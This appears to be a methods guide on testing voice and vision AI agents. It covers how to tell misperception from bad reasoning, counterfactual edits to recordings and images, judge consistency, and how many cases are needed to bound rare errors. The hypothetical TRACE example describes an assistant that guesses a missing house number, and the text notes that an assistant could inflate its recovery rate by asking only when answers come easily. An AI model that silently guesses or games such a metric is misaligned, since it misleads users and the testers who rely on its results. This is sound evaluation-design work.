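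The description should contain the same information as the original, including the irrelevant parts. If a bystander calls out "fifty" in the recording, a description that gives only the customer's words removes the distractor as well as the need to listen. The tester can try both the full description and the shorter one. If the model does better with the full description than with the recording, that suggests a hearing problem. A further improvement with the shorter description suggests that the model chose the wrong evidence.

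Even so, the gain can be misleading. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as pictures of text. On school maths problems, InternVL3-8B got 78% right from text and 43% from pictures. But when the model copied out the text from each picture and was given that copy in a new request, it got 88% right, so it must have read most of the pictures well enough.

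An analysis of 4,195 errors across the models concluded that pictures make models reason less. When given pictures, the models wrote responses that were 5 to 19 times shorter, and they often skipped the working. The model's own transcription of the picture is therefore a useful third condition.

| Comparison | What a gain suggests |
|---|---|
| Picture → model's own copy as text | The picture affected how the model worked on the problem |
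| Model's own copy → correct text | The copy contained reading errors |

Having a model work from its own copy can also change its score. InternVL3-8B did 10 points better with its own copy than with the original text, which can't be due to better information. GPT-5.2 scored 68% on the same problems with its copy, compared with about 96% with pictures or text. Differences in layout or instructions may explain some of this, so a tester should keep both as similar as possible across conditions. Changing only the font shifted accuracy by up to 47 points, and handwriting lowered it most. A test for a computer-use agent should therefore use real screenshots of the software rather than text drawn for the test.

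A speech test must also use the same wording in its spoken and written versions. When Chiba and colleagues reworded their command-line tasks for speaking, the agent's success rate fell from 40.8% to 36.4%, even though the tasks were still given as text. A tester who compared speech with the original text could mistake the effect of rewording for recogniser errors, although a drop of this size could also be due to chance.

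### Asking the model what it perceives

A tester can check more directly by asking about the facts the task depends on. Before the assistant places an order, for example, the tester might ask, "What house number did the customer give?" Chung and colleagues wrote roughly seven such questions for each of 926 geometry problems, covering every fact the solution needed. They also had an equivalent text description of each diagram, so they could sort the failed problems into four groups.

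| Answers the questions about the diagram | Solves the problem from the description | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Perception |
| Yes | No | Reasoning |
| No | No | Both |
| Yes | Yes | Something in combining the two |

The last group contains the errors that don't fit the other groups, and it may include small perceptual problems that the questions missed. As training improved the models' perception and reasoning, this group made up a growing share of the remaining errors. For a computer-use agent, it would also include errors in locating items on the screen.

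Requiring more right answers per case lowers the pass rate. If a case requires seven, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will pass only about 70% of cases, assuming independent errors. With one question per case, it would pass 95%. The tester should decide beforehand which facts the task needs and ask only about those.

A question can also change what the model does. When asked about the house number, the assistant may listen for something it would otherwise have missed. *Reading, Not Thinking* tested models by telling them to write out all the text in a picture and then solve the problem in the same response. On a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 91% to 0% for InternVL3-8B but rose from 92% to 98% for GPT-5.2. A score of exactly zero suggests that InternVL3-8B stopped giving usable answers rather than lost the ability to read.

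To avoid this, the tester can save the state just before the action and question only a copy, leaving the original run undisturbed. A correct answer shows that the model could extract the number, but not that it used the number in the original run. An answer-altering pair can test whether it did. If the copy reports "sixteen" but the original run still orders for fifteen, the assistant had the information and didn't use it.

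The question should also be about the current screen. One type of multiple-choice question in *MPR-GUI* (2025) asks what will happen after an action, such as whether a panel will open. A model can read every label correctly and still predict wrongly, so a wrong answer doesn't show that it misread the screen. The agent should also answer the question itself, because another model can't report what the agent perceives. The small watcher model in NightWatch, the system by Su and colleagues, has this limit.

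### TRACE and the missing house number

In September 2026, Ivry and colleagues published TRACE (Task, Recording, Acoustics, Comparison and Effects), a procedure for testing voice agents that combines several of these ideas. Their worked example is the package for fifteen Oak Street.

The assistant's task is to end with exactly one active order for number 15, within a limit on time and turns. It must not place a wrong order, even if it later cancels it, or order before the customer has given the number. The tester writes these rules down before running any tests.

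To make the acoustic change, the tester marks where "fifteen" begins and ends in the recording and replaces that stretch with silence of the same length. The tester also checks that nothing else, such as the customer's account, reveals the number, because if something does, asking for the number is no longer the only right response.

The test plays the original and the changed recording to the same assistant in separate conversations, with the same settings and no existing orders. A simulated customer follows the same rule in both. In some pairs the customer supplies the number when asked, and in others it gives up and leaves.

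Ivry and colleagues illustrate the effects with ten pairs. All the figures are hypothetical.

| | Original recording | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Took a forbidden action | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Reached the goal without a forbidden action | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Recovered after a question or correction | 1 of 1 | 6 of 8 |
| Extra customer turns per conversation | 0.1 | 0.8 |

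With the original recording, the assistant places nine orders correctly and gets one wrong, which it cancels and replaces after the customer objects. With the number removed, it asks for it and then orders correctly six times. It asks two more times but the customer leaves, and the other two times it guesses "fifteen" and happens to be right.

A tester who checked only the final orders would see success fall from 100% to 80%. If forbidden actions also count as failures, success falls from 90% to 60%. Checking only the final orders would miss the two guesses and the package that nearly went to the wrong house.

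The assistant responded correctly to the recording in eight of ten conversations, including those where it noticed the gap and asked about it but the customer left. In the other two, it invented a number. The 60% success rate doesn't measure misreading, so a test for misreading should also report how many responses to the recording were correct.

The recovery rate has a different weakness. It covers only conversations in which somebody tried to fix a problem, so the two guesses don't affect it. An assistant could reach a perfect recovery rate by asking only when the answer was easy to get and guessing the rest of the time.

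Ten pairs would also be too few for a real test. If successes dropped from nine to six, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25, even if all the differences went the same way. At least six pairs would have to differ in the same direction to bring it below 0.05.

Ivry and colleagues haven't yet tried TRACE on real agents. In their example the customer's reply is always clear, whereas a caller on a noisy street would probably be hard to hear the second time too. They suggest using the results to choose a fix, then repeating the same pairs with and without it. If asking for the whole instruction again often fails, for instance, the developer could have the assistant ask, "What is the street number?" The developer should then test the fix on new cases, because it may work only on the ones that prompted it.

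### Can the model detect the edit?

A model may respond to signs of editing rather than to the missing information. *From Knowing to Abstaining* describes a benchmark that made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A simple classifier that saw the picture but not the question could tell answerable from unanswerable cases more than 99% of the time. A model could therefore learn to decline whenever it sees a blank cell.

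A tester can fix this by blanking out an irrelevant cell in the answerable version, much as Huang and colleagues put noise over minor words. Because minor words are often short, the length of the noise might still reveal the answer, so a careful tester would match the lengths. Scores changed depending on whether the researchers used white noise, silence, music or other voices, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

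Pictures from an image generator also need a control. One control is to pass a picture through the editor with no change requested, then compare the result with the original, as in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026). If accuracy drops on these copies as well, the editor is part of the cause. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) redrew the unaltered pictures with the same image model used for the altered ones, so that both pictures in each pair shared its style.

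Another option is to use unedited videos that show a scene but not the answer, as *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) does with ClueProbe. It changes either the question or the video on the same items to find out which one the response follows. Unedited videos are more realistic, but the tester has less control over what else differs between them.

### Voices, leaked questions and judges

Synthetic voices let a tester change one word and keep everything else the same, which is hard with people. But they can be too easy for a model to understand, as the results for children's speech showed. A reasonable compromise is to build the pairs with synthetic speech and repeat a sample with real callers. If performance drops by a similar amount between versions for both kinds of speech, the synthetic pairs are probably good enough for comparing fixes.

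Models may have seen public test questions in training. To check for this, Chung and colleagues drew new diagrams for existing geometry problems. With most training methods, models did about as well on the new diagrams as on the originals, but models trained to imitate worked examples with pictures did much worse on the new ones. A tester can do the same with a screen by changing the names, prices and layout, and should keep some test cases private.

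Ordinary software should do the scoring where possible, for instance by checking that the delivery database contains one order to number 15. Free-form replies need a person or a judge model, and judge models vary from run to run. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one model judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 (87%). Judging errors that are equally common in both versions of a pair mostly make a real difference harder to detect. It is worse if the judge is more lenient with one version, for example by accepting "I'm not sure, but I'll send it to fifteen" as a request for clarification. People should therefore check a sample from each version without knowing which version they are reading.

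### How many cases does a rare error need?

A courier that takes 1,000 orders a day and gets 1% of the addresses wrong will misdirect ten packages daily. A test of 50 orders would probably find none of these errors. If each order has an independent chance p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n orders is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1% and n at 50, the chance of seeing no failures is 61%. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this mistake in its own project. At the three lowest failure rates, all 0.1% or below, the researchers ran 90 sets of 50 trials and saw no failures. The formula predicts almost no failures at those rates, so the results gave no information about how the model behaves when a failure does occur.

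To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the tester needs enough cases to bring the chance of a clean result at that rate down to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299.

A single failure among the 299 invalidates the claim, so a tester who wants to allow for some failures has to plan a larger test from the start.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% |
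|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Even a good assistant can fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 orders without an error.

The cases must also be different from one another. Running 100 recordings three times each gives 300 results, but an assistant that mishears a particular accent will probably mishear it all three times. The bound applies only to the kind of case tested, so finding no errors in 299 quiet recordings doesn't show how often the assistant will mishear callers beside a busy road.

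Some errors deserve more weight than others. Asking an unnecessary question wastes a few seconds, while sending medicine to the wrong house could hurt someone. A tester can set a separate limit for each kind of error and use most of the cases to test for the serious ones. To bound the rate of a serious error at 0.1% instead of 1%, the tester needs 2,995 cases without a failure.
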